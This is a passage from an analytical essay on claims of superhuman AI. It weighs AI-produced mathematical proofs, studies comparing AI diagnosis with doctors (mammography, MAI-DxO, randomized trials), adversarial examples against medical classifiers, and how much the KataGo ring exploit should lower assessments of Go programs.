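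| System | Problems solved | 95% interval for the success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | $36 |
| System built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | at most 31% | about $2,000 |

The two systems that use GPT-6 Astra did much better than OpenAI's 9.3%, though a different model produced that figure. The main reason is probably that they worked on problems with known short solutions, which a system is much more likely to solve than open problems. First Proof therefore gives better evidence of reliability but weaker evidence that a system exceeds human ability, because people had already solved every problem in it.

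### The part played by people

OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Alpöge played a larger part in the Riemann proof. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. He says that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore shows what a professional number theorist and Claude could do together in about six weeks, with another company's recent result to build on, but not that Claude would have found the proof from a one-line request.

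A person may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has many problems.

The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is a rare case in which we can measure how much human ideas contributed. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and many results in computer science depended on the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, that it can be lowered to 1.9992. The result matters for theory and not for speed, since it would save about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

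An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams said on the first page of their paper. They simplified the argument, added missing citations and strengthened the result. But Vassilevska Williams recognised the approach, which she and her student Shyan Akmal had tried without success on other cases a few years earlier. They had not returned to Akmal's notes from March 2023.

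She then gave those notes and two published papers to two of Anthropic's public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had one run with the notes, and each completed the central step in under half an hour and the rest soon after. Without the notes, each model failed all three of its runs. If the notes had made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 28 chance that both successes came in the runs with the notes. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the public models could finish the proof once given the idea, but couldn't find the idea themselves. It doesn't show how much help the internal model needed.

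*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on guidance in 60 research projects that had reference results. Eighteen AI systems averaged 50.9 points out of 100 with full instructions, 29.1 with only the name or type of method, and 26.6 when they had to choose the method themselves. Most of the loss came from removing the detailed procedure. The best system still scored 51.6 without guidance on method, and newer models have since appeared, so the averages probably understate what the best systems can now do alone.

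Using earlier work doesn't make a result less valid, since every mathematician does it, but failing to credit that work makes an AI system's contribution look larger than it was. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. First Proof's reviewers found the same weakness on a smaller scale, judging the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

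### Proof and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The signatories fear that a flood of hurried solutions will leave nobody to do that work.

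Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed. A formally verified proof gives them one more true statement to build on, whether a person or a machine produced it. In the same article, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but says universities have long rewarded people for publishing many papers and can hardly blame machines for producing results efficiently.

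Nguyen is right that a proof is a proof, but the medallists' point still limits what the proof shows about the system. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, colleagues would expect her to be able to explain the main idea and apply it elsewhere. As with the bar exam, nobody has established that we can expect the same of a language model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

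Explaining a proof is already a separate skill from finding one, and AI systems are weaker at it. In First Proof, a third of the best system's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but his draft of 22 November still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove outright. Three days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, which at least gives people much less to understand.

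## Medical claims, from test cases to patients

Diagnosis has no equivalent of a proof checker, which can reject a faulty proof before anyone relies on it, and doctors often learn that a diagnosis was wrong only when the patient gets worse. A claim that AI is better than doctors therefore needs evidence about patients, but most studies that compare the two use old scans or written cases. Those studies often report large advantages for AI, while studies of real use have found smaller advantages and sometimes none.

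### Reading mammograms

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and others, mostly at Google, reported in *Nature* that their system read mammograms better than radiologists. They ran it on old scans from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States, and used later medical records to find out who had cancer. The system's false alarm rate was lower than that of the radiologists who had first read the scans, by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States. The share of cancers it missed was also lower, by 2.7 points in Britain and 9.4 in the United States. In a separate test, six radiologists read 500 of the American scans, and the system did better than each of them.

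In Britain, however, two radiologists read every scan, and the screening programme has a procedure for settling disagreements. The system was only about as accurate as this process. So even in this study, whether the system outperformed humans depended on whether it was compared with one radiologist or with the programme.

Karoline Freeman and others reviewed the field for the *BMJ* in 2021 and were much less impressed. In three large studies covering 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none matched two or more radiologists deciding together. AI did better in all five smaller studies, but nearly half the women in them had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 at an ordinary screening. Radiologists who read such a set of scans in a laboratory, knowing that no patient depends on the answer, may read them differently than they would at work.

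### "Superhuman" on written cases

One group put the word "superhuman" in the title of its paper. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models on several sets of written cases and on the records of real emergency patients. They reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". Four of their comparisons on written cases came out like this:

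| Task | Cases | Model | Experienced doctors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the reasoning (share of perfect scores) | 20 | 98% | 35% | yes |
| Listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss | 18 | 92% | not significantly lower | no |
| Deciding what to do next for the patient | 5 | 86% | 34% | yes |
| Working out the diagnosis | 6 | 97% | 74% | narrowly no |

These are strong results, but they don't support "in every experiment". For the diagnosis cases, the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from just below zero to 41 points. The largest experiment used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and compared the model with GPT-4 and older programs, not with doctors. At estimating the probability of a disease, the model did about as well as GPT-4, and it was clearly better than both GPT-4 and people on only one of five topics.

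The emergency cases are the most valuable part of the paper, because the patients were real and the researchers chose them at random. The model and two experienced doctors read the same records at three stages of each visit and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. They could hardly ever tell whether a list came from the model or a doctor, and answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

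The study covered 76 patients when *Science* published it in April 2026. At triage, when the records contained the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, while the two doctors did so in 55.3% and 50.0%, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). That is 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the doctors. With more information, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* gives the same figures after opening with the claim that AI "annihilated" the doctors.

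A lead of 9 to 13 patients over two doctors at one Boston hospital is good evidence that the model can give useful second opinions, but very weak evidence about how it compares with doctors in general. The published version no longer has "superhuman" in its title or abstract. It says that the model "outperformed physician baselines", which is a better description.

The task also covered only a small part of emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that the exact diagnosis often matters less. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects that the press release referred to emergency room decisions, when the study tested second opinions based on text. Wei Xing,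 of the University of Sheffield, points out that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those with unusual symptoms.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 29 standard written cases to 21 models. The models did worst at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), which is the skill the emergency study measured. They did better at naming the final diagnosis and managing the case. The two studies don't contradict each other, since a model can be worse at differential diagnosis than at other tasks and still be better at it than two doctors.

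### Doctors who use the model

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects eight comparisons between doctors and AI, including the one by Brodeur and colleagues. The table shows six of the others, with scores in percent.

| Task | Doctors in the study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 written cases | 50 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
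| Management, 5 written cases | 92 | 36 | 43 | 44 |
| Right diagnosis among ten guesses, 302 NEJM cases | 20 | 44 | 52 | 59 |
| Right diagnosis among three guesses, 159 text chats with actors | 20 | 76 | n/a | 90 |
| Suitable plan after the first visit, 100 scenarios with actors | 21 | 72 | n/a | 95 |
| Diagnosis from hospital records, 311 cases | 10 | 78 | n/a | 88 |

AI scored higher every time, but the conditions often favoured it. In both studies with actors, the doctors had to communicate by text chat, which they were not used to, and could not examine anyone. The hospital records covered only eight diagnoses.

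In the first three rows, doctors who used AI scored lower than the AI did alone. The two scores were almost equal on the management cases, and Xing suggests that the doctors may have deferred to the model without noticing. That is hard to believe as a general explanation, because in the first row doctors using the same model, GPT-4, scored 76 on the diagnostic cases, 16 points below the model alone. Those doctors must often have ignored good advice or failed to get it.

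### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Most written cases hand over all the facts at once. A doctor usually has to find them, and every test costs money. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built a test that includes this part of the work, from 304 difficult NEJM cases:

1. The doctor or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A language model that has the full case file answers them, and makes up a plausible result if the published case doesn't contain one.
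3. It commits to one diagnosis. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The company's doctors checked the grading of 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the grader on 5, usually because they thought it was too strict. Doctors also reviewed 508 answers from step 2 and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any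 tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

Most of the panel's accuracy came from the underlying model. o3 alone solved 78.6% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel and a budget, it solved 79.9% for about $2,400. A more expensive version that combined several panels solved 85.5%.

The 21 doctors in the preprint solved 19.9% of the cases. They were general practitioners and hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues did not let them consult any outside source, and ruled out web searches because the cases and their answers are online. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which does little to encourage care, and the doctors spent under 12 minutes on the average case.

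The version in *Science*, from October 2026, is fairer to the doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the result, and 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the doctors' scores with and without reference materials:

| Cases and conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, no references (2025 preprint) | 20% | 80% to 85.5% | 60 to 66 |
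| NEJM cases, no references (2026) | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| NEJM cases, textbooks and web search (2026) | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 47% | 80% | 33 |

Letting the doctors use reference materials narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, which is still very large. The first version's headline claim was that the system was four times as accurate as doctors. This became "more than twice as accurate" in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), mainly because the doctors could look things up. Memorised answers probably don't explain the remaining gap, because the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

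The gap was smaller again on the emergency cases, because the doctors did better while MAI-DxO scored about the same. NEJM picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive, so a comparison based on them shows doctors near their worst.

The choice of doctors matters at least as much as what they could read. 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or whole teams handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had already made the same point and asked whether the proper comparison is one doctor or a hospital. We know that doctors eventually diagnosed all 304 cases because the journal published the answers. It would be unfair to score hospitals at 100% on that basis, since cases that nobody solves are less likely to be published. But the study does show a system outperforming individual generalists on problems that teams of doctors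 had solved.

Every patient in the NEJM set was seriously ill, so the preprint could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease in people with nothing much wrong, who are common in general practice. A program that suspected rare diseases too readily would seldom lose points on these cases, but in a clinic it would send healthy people for biopsies.

Both case sets are simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) rightly notes that they did not show what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital where Brodeur and colleagues did their emergency study.

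### When the public asks the questions

In all these tests, the questions came from a person or program with some medical knowledge. Very few evaluations of medical language models include conversations with patients, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026, Andrew Bean and others at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 British adults to read a description of a medical problem and decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

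| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a language model did no better than the control group. They often left out important symptoms, and many didn't pick the right condition when the model listed it among several others. The models' advice also depended on wording. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

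The participants were acting out a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the drop from about 95% to under 35% is so large that a score from the first row cannot support any claim about the second. Bean and others also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. This counts against the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to use simulated users for most testing and bring in people only near release.

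### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can show whether an AI system changes what happens to patients. Without randomization, it is hard to know whether patients did better because of the system or because they were different to begin with. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so the researchers had to correct for differences between the two groups of women, and they could do so only for differences they had measured.

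The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores. These radiologists could also see areas the system had marked as suspicious.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some have grown since the screening, but others were visible and the radiologists missed them. The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026:

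| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial shows that the new procedure is not much worse on this measure and may be better. An earlier analysis found that AI-supported screening also cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

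MASAI provides the best evidence discussed so far for any system in medicine, but it doesn't concern a superhuman system. The trial compared two ways of organising people's work, and a radiologist still read every scan.

A trial can also show that a measured improvement makes no difference to patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* describes a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that advised staff improved the way they documented diagnoses and treatment plans. It did not change how often treatment failed, the outcome the researchers had chosen to judge it by. Many patients at such clinics would recover whatever the staff wrote down, so even a real improvement in diagnosis may help only a few of them. Ranji warns that evaluators of medical AI risk repeating the mistake hospitals made in measuring quality of care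 when they adopted measures of good procedure with little evidence that these led to better health.

### Altered questions and altered images

None of these studies looked for the cases a system handles worst. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and others did so for exam questions. They replaced the correct answers to multiple-choice questions from a medical exam with "None of the other answers", and had a clinician confirm that this was now correct. On the 68 questions that remained, all six models lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost about 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 lost 38.

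A model that had worked out the answer from the patient's symptoms should have detected that the answer was missing. The large drops in score suggest that some models relied partly on recognising familiar pairs of questions and answers. Doctors would probably find the altered questions harder too, and without their scores it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models. The reasoning models' scores fell much less than the others', so the result may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

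Images allow subtler changes. Samuel Finlayson and others showed in *Science* in 2019 that altering a photograph of a harmless mole with noise too faint for a person to see could make a classifier label the mole cancerous with high confidence. Rotating the photograph, which needed no calculation, could also be enough.

In these attacks, as in those on KataGo, someone searches for an input that makes the system fail. But patients, unlike Go players facing a program, hardly ever want it to fail. Finlayson and others looked for people who might, and found that their motives were mostly financial. For example, a doctor could alter an image so that an insurer's software approves an unnecessary operation, or a company might do the same to improve the results of a drug trial. Anyone who uses AI to approve payments should therefore test it against attackers, much as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo.

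### Unusual patients and different hospitals

In diagnosis itself, the hard case is usually a patient who differs from most of those in the training data, and such patients arrive without anyone steering the system towards them.

In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and others studied a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, and about 80% of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a tube. The researchers measured how often the program scored an X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than one without. It did so 94% of the time when the collapsed lung had been treated with a tube, and 77% of the time when it hadn't. The program had apparently learned to look for the tube. The overall figure of 87% concealed how much worse it did on untreated patients, who are the ones it was supposed to find.

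A change of hospital can have a similar effect. In 2018 John Zech and others trained a program to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. By the same kind of measure, it scored 93% on new X-rays from those institutions and 82% on X-rays from a third. Programs could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so a program could improve its score by recognising the hospital, which would not work elsewhere.

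Burden treats this as a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting of the study. For example, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London says in the Science Media Centre's collection that success on case descriptions from Boston shows little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. Faisal has a stake in the argument because he leads a project to build a European medical model, but the X-ray results support him.

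### What an accuracy of 95% can hide

Suppose a system is right in 95% of all cases, but only in 60% of those with a particular condition, which makes up 2% of cases. Its accuracy on everything else must then be

(0.95 − 0.02 × 0.60) / 0.98 ≈ 95.7%.

The weakness therefore lowers the overall score by only 0.7 points. Even if the system missed the condition every time, it would still score 93.8%.

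Suppose doctors are right in 93% of all cases and in 90% of cases where the patient has the condition. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have it.

| Errors per 10,000 patients | System | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 80 | 20 |
| All other patients | 420 | 680 |
| Total | 500 | 700 |

The system makes 200 fewer errors than the doctors, so it outperforms them by the usual standard, but it also misses the condition in 60 more patients. That may be a good exchange for a slow-growing skin complaint, but probably not for a torn artery. The system makes 260 fewer errors among the other patients, so the doctors do less harm overall if missing the condition is more than 260/60, or about 4.3, times as harmful as an average error among those patients.

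The comparison also depends on how many of a hospital's patients have the condition, just as the rock player's rating depended on how many opponents chose paper. At a specialist centre where 20% of patients have it, the different mix of patients alone would lower the system's accuracy to 88.6% and the doctors' only to 92.4%. The doctors are more accurate wherever the condition makes up more than about 8% of cases.

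An ordinary test would probably not reveal the problem. Among 500 typical patients, about ten would have the condition, and the system would get about six of them right. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%. To measure the 60% to within 10 points, researchers would need about 92 patients with the condition. They could test roughly 4,600 typical patients or search deliberately for those with the condition. The search would require much less testing, but somebody has to suspect the condition first, just as researchers in the X-ray study had to think of looking for tubes.

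The study by Brodeur and colleagues included 76 emergency patients, far too few for this kind of analysis. A condition that affects 2% of patients would have appeared in only one or two of them.

### The call for a test of medical superintelligence

A *Nature Medicine* comment calls for standardised tests, built around clinical tasks, before hospitals use systems that their makers describe as superintelligent. It describes current benchmarks as inadequate for this purpose, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). Researchers at Flinders University in Australia made a similar case in *Science*. According to TUN's *Medical AI Outpaces Safety Checks, Researchers Warn*, they argue that high test scores are not the same as safe and effective care.

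*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* accepts that AI has matched or outperformed doctors on selected tasks. But most of the studies it reviews rely on simulated or tidied-up cases, and it concludes that these studies "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". It then lists nine newer benchmarks, several of which measure things that exams don't.

The NOHARM benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a general practitioner asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. Among 31 language models, the worst made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Safety was only moderately correlated with scores on tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that picks the model with the best exam results may not get the safest one. Another benchmark, SCT-Bench, tests whether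 a model revises its judgment by the right amount when it receives new and conflicting information. According to the comment, models that answer nearly every exam question correctly may still do poorly on this test.

PhysicianBench is closer to a doctor's daily work. A model has to find information in a patient's records, reach a decision, place the orders and write the notes. An average task takes 27 calls to the record system. If a single wrong call made the task fail, a model that got each call right 99% of the time would complete only about 76% of tasks of that length.

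These are clear improvements on exam questions, and they make it easier to identify the kinds of errors a system makes. But none of the nine follows patients after the recommendation or order, so a system could do well on all of them and, like the one in Kenya, not change the rate of treatment failure.

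## How far one exploit should lower an assessment

A loss to the ring attack should count for more against KataGo than an ordinary loss, because a Go player who knows the attack can try to set it up in every game. Patients, by contrast, hardly ever try to present a diagnostic program with the case it handles worst. People who accept all the experimental results still disagree about how much more a loss to the ring attack should count.

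### Whether any Go program is superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues for its title on the grounds that a program isn't superhuman if people can reliably beat it, and that strong amateurs can reliably beat the best Go programs.

Most of the criticism in the comments concerned the amateurs. One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy and that the weakness might be peculiar to KataGo. A computer clearly did help, and Engadget's headline was *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. But the commenter withdrew the point about KataGo after one of the attack's developers replied. Kellin Pelrine had also beaten Leela Zero by hand, and a video showed two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudging the same kind of position. David Wu also tried such positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them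 badly.

The claim about amateurs therefore had good evidence in early 2023. It is less certain now because the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

More games can't settle what "superhuman" means. The post at first described Go as "unsolved", but the author dropped the wording after commenters objected that a solved game is one where people know the result of perfect play. Nobody has ever known that for Go, and a program can beat everyone in a game that isn't solved. "Superhuman" has no such technical definition. KataGo easily has a higher average than any person, but the version that Pelrine beat doesn't have a winning record against everyone.

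By July 2024, the people closest to the experiments were qualifying the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the research on defences, says his group has started to say "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's wording is more useful because anyone can test average and worst-case performance separately. It also removes much of the dispute, which is largely about which of the two "superhuman" implies when used alone.

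### Preparing against a champion

The post's author extends his comparison between Pelrine and a well-prepared chess player. He argues that if he beat Magnus Carlsen with a refutation found by a computer or a friend, nobody would say that the computer or the friend had won. In his view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score doesn't depend on where they learned them.

But preparation normally gains much less than the ring attack. A refutation gives the player a better position in one opening, and he still has to beat Carlsen from there. Carlsen can also choose another opening or, as another commenter suggests, may already have an answer that he has kept out of public games. The attacker trained against KataGo plays badly from the start, falls far behind and still wins almost every time.

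The author accepts part of this. He doubts that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could use. He says that if the computer advised two silly opening moves that somehow gave Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him. He gives more weight to the simplicity of the trick than to the strength of the computer that found it.

The ring attack is a borderline case by that test. Pelrine needed real skill to carry it out, but the attacking program he learned it from plays at a beginner's level against people. His wins are therefore strong evidence that KataGo has a weakness, but they are little help in predicting how he would do against it in an ordinary game.

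The same critic then imagined a training program that could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times. The critic doubted that someone who used the results to beat the real Carlsen would really have beaten him. The author replied that nobody can memorise millions of winning lines, so the training would have to produce a general idea that a person could apply to new positions. In his view, playing chess consists of applying such ideas.

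### Whether people have similar weaknesses

The simulated Carlsen also raises a question of fairness, since no person has ever faced an attack like the one on KataGo. The attacker learned from about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn between games. At two games a day, a person would need almost 1,400 years to play that many, and would remember the earlier ones. There is no known trick that lets beginners beat Carlsen, but nobody has been able to search for one this way.

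Leela's odds games are the nearest thing to such a search. According to Leela Chess Zero, the developers tuned a special network in knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. In March 2024 a regular network gave the grandmaster David Navara knight odds and scored 25% in the six games at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In December the special network scored 80% in ten games at the same odds and speed against Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, according to Leela Chess Zero. Sixteen games against two people can't measure the improvement precisely, but it was clearly large.

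The developers gained more by changing how Leela predicts its opponent's replies. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with an ordinary search, Leela gets better at odds games only up to a point. Beyond it, Leela starts to play like the strongest engines in normal chess, which are weaker at giving odds. The new method works as follows:

1. Leela searches the opponent's possible replies in the usual way until it reaches a set number of visits.
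2. It then freezes the proportions in which it has examined those replies, so it keeps expecting the mistakes of a weaker player.
3. It goes on searching its own moves more deeply.

This change added about 150 Elo points against people online, so part of Leela's success in odds games comes from fitting its play to human errors.

These results show that people have weaknesses a program can learn to use, but they don't show that people have one like KataGo's. Leela is much better than its opponents at ordinary chess, so its wins aren't exploits in the strict sense. Its developers also targeted people in general, though *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could in principle adapt to a particular player, which would be closer to the attack on KataGo.

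People also err much less against Leela Chess Zero when they have time to think. The December 2025 report from Jerusalem compares slow games with blitz, with Leela playing without a rook in both. In the slow games, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. In blitz, its performance rating was 2909 against some of the world's top 50. The report estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 points to people. More time helped KataGo much less, since it still lost most of its games to the ring attacker with ten million visits a move.

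Image recognition allows a more direct comparison. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes small changes, computed to fool neural networks, that also affect how people classify pictures. They affect machines far more, but the comparison favours people because the researchers designed the changes using machine models. Changes designed using a model of human vision might affect people more strongly.

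### Learning from a loss

A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* gives a better reason to treat people and programs differently. If someone finds a strategy that beats human experts, the experts will remember losing to it or hear about it, and it won't work the next time, but an AI system will keep losing to the same strategy until somebody retrains it.

Suppose a champion wins 99% of ordinary games, loses three games to a new trick and then learns how to answer it. Over 100 games against the same opponent, the champion would score about 96%. A program that doesn't learn during the match and wins 3% of games against the trick would score about 3% in a match of any length. In a three-game match, though, the champion would lose every game.

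People don't always learn this fast. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played 16 blitz games against Leela with an extra knight. He won the first, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura still lost 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook.

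This is weak evidence against the commenter's claim, because Leela beat Nakamura in complicated positions with little time on the clock, not by repeating one trick he could learn to avoid. Pelrine, by contrast, beat KataGo repeatedly with much the same trick.

The comparison also changes if a program's developers count as part of the system. KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack, and the original attacker stopped winning. They needed months, while a professional might adapt after an evening of losses, but everyone who downloads the new network gets the improvement at once. So it is fair to hold repeated losses against the version that suffered them, but less fair to assume that the next version will lose in the same way.

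### How often the exploit comes up

The effect of an exploit on a program's average depends mostly on how often it arises. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games and 3% of games in which the exploit arises. If it arises in a share f of games, the overall win rate is

0.99 × (1 − f) + 0.03 × f = 0.99 − 0.96f.

| Share of games with the exploit | Overall win rate | Elo lead over the opponents |
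|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 798 |
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 782 |
| 1% | 98.0% | 680 |
| 10% | 89.4% | 370 |
| 51% | 50% | 0 |
| All | 3% | −604 |

At 0.1%, the win rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points and the rating by 16 points, a change too small to notice in a list of engines. If every opponent can force the exploit, the program loses almost every game.

Wu estimates that large rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, which puts ordinary play near the top of the table. Even 0.1% may exaggerate the effect, because when a ring does arise, an ordinary opponent hasn't planned the whole game around capturing it.

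Once people know about an exploit, f depends on how many opponents can use it as well as on the program. If one opponent in a thousand knows the attack and can always carry it out, f is 0.1%. If a popular video teaches it to one in ten, f is 10% and the program's lead drops by more than 400 points, although the program hasn't changed. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough that a person can be taught it and then beat the programs unaided.

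The choice of f should therefore depend on what people use the program for. A student who reviews her own games with KataGo will rarely meet a large ring, so f is close to zero. Someone who offers a prize to anyone who can beat the program should assume f is close to 1.

### What makes an exploit more informative

A demonstrated exploit immediately lowers the assessment of a system's worst-case performance. It is harder to decide how much the exploit should raise the estimate of undiscovered weaknesses.

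The existence of an exploit is not surprising in itself. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had to have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. They didn't know how hard the weak spots would be to find, since self-play tends to remove the ones that are easy to find. The effort the search took is therefore an important part of the result.

Suppose that one program in five has many serious weaknesses and the others have few. A small search finds an exploit in 80% of the programs with many weaknesses and 10% of the others. A huge search finds one in 99% of the programs with many weaknesses and 80% of the others.

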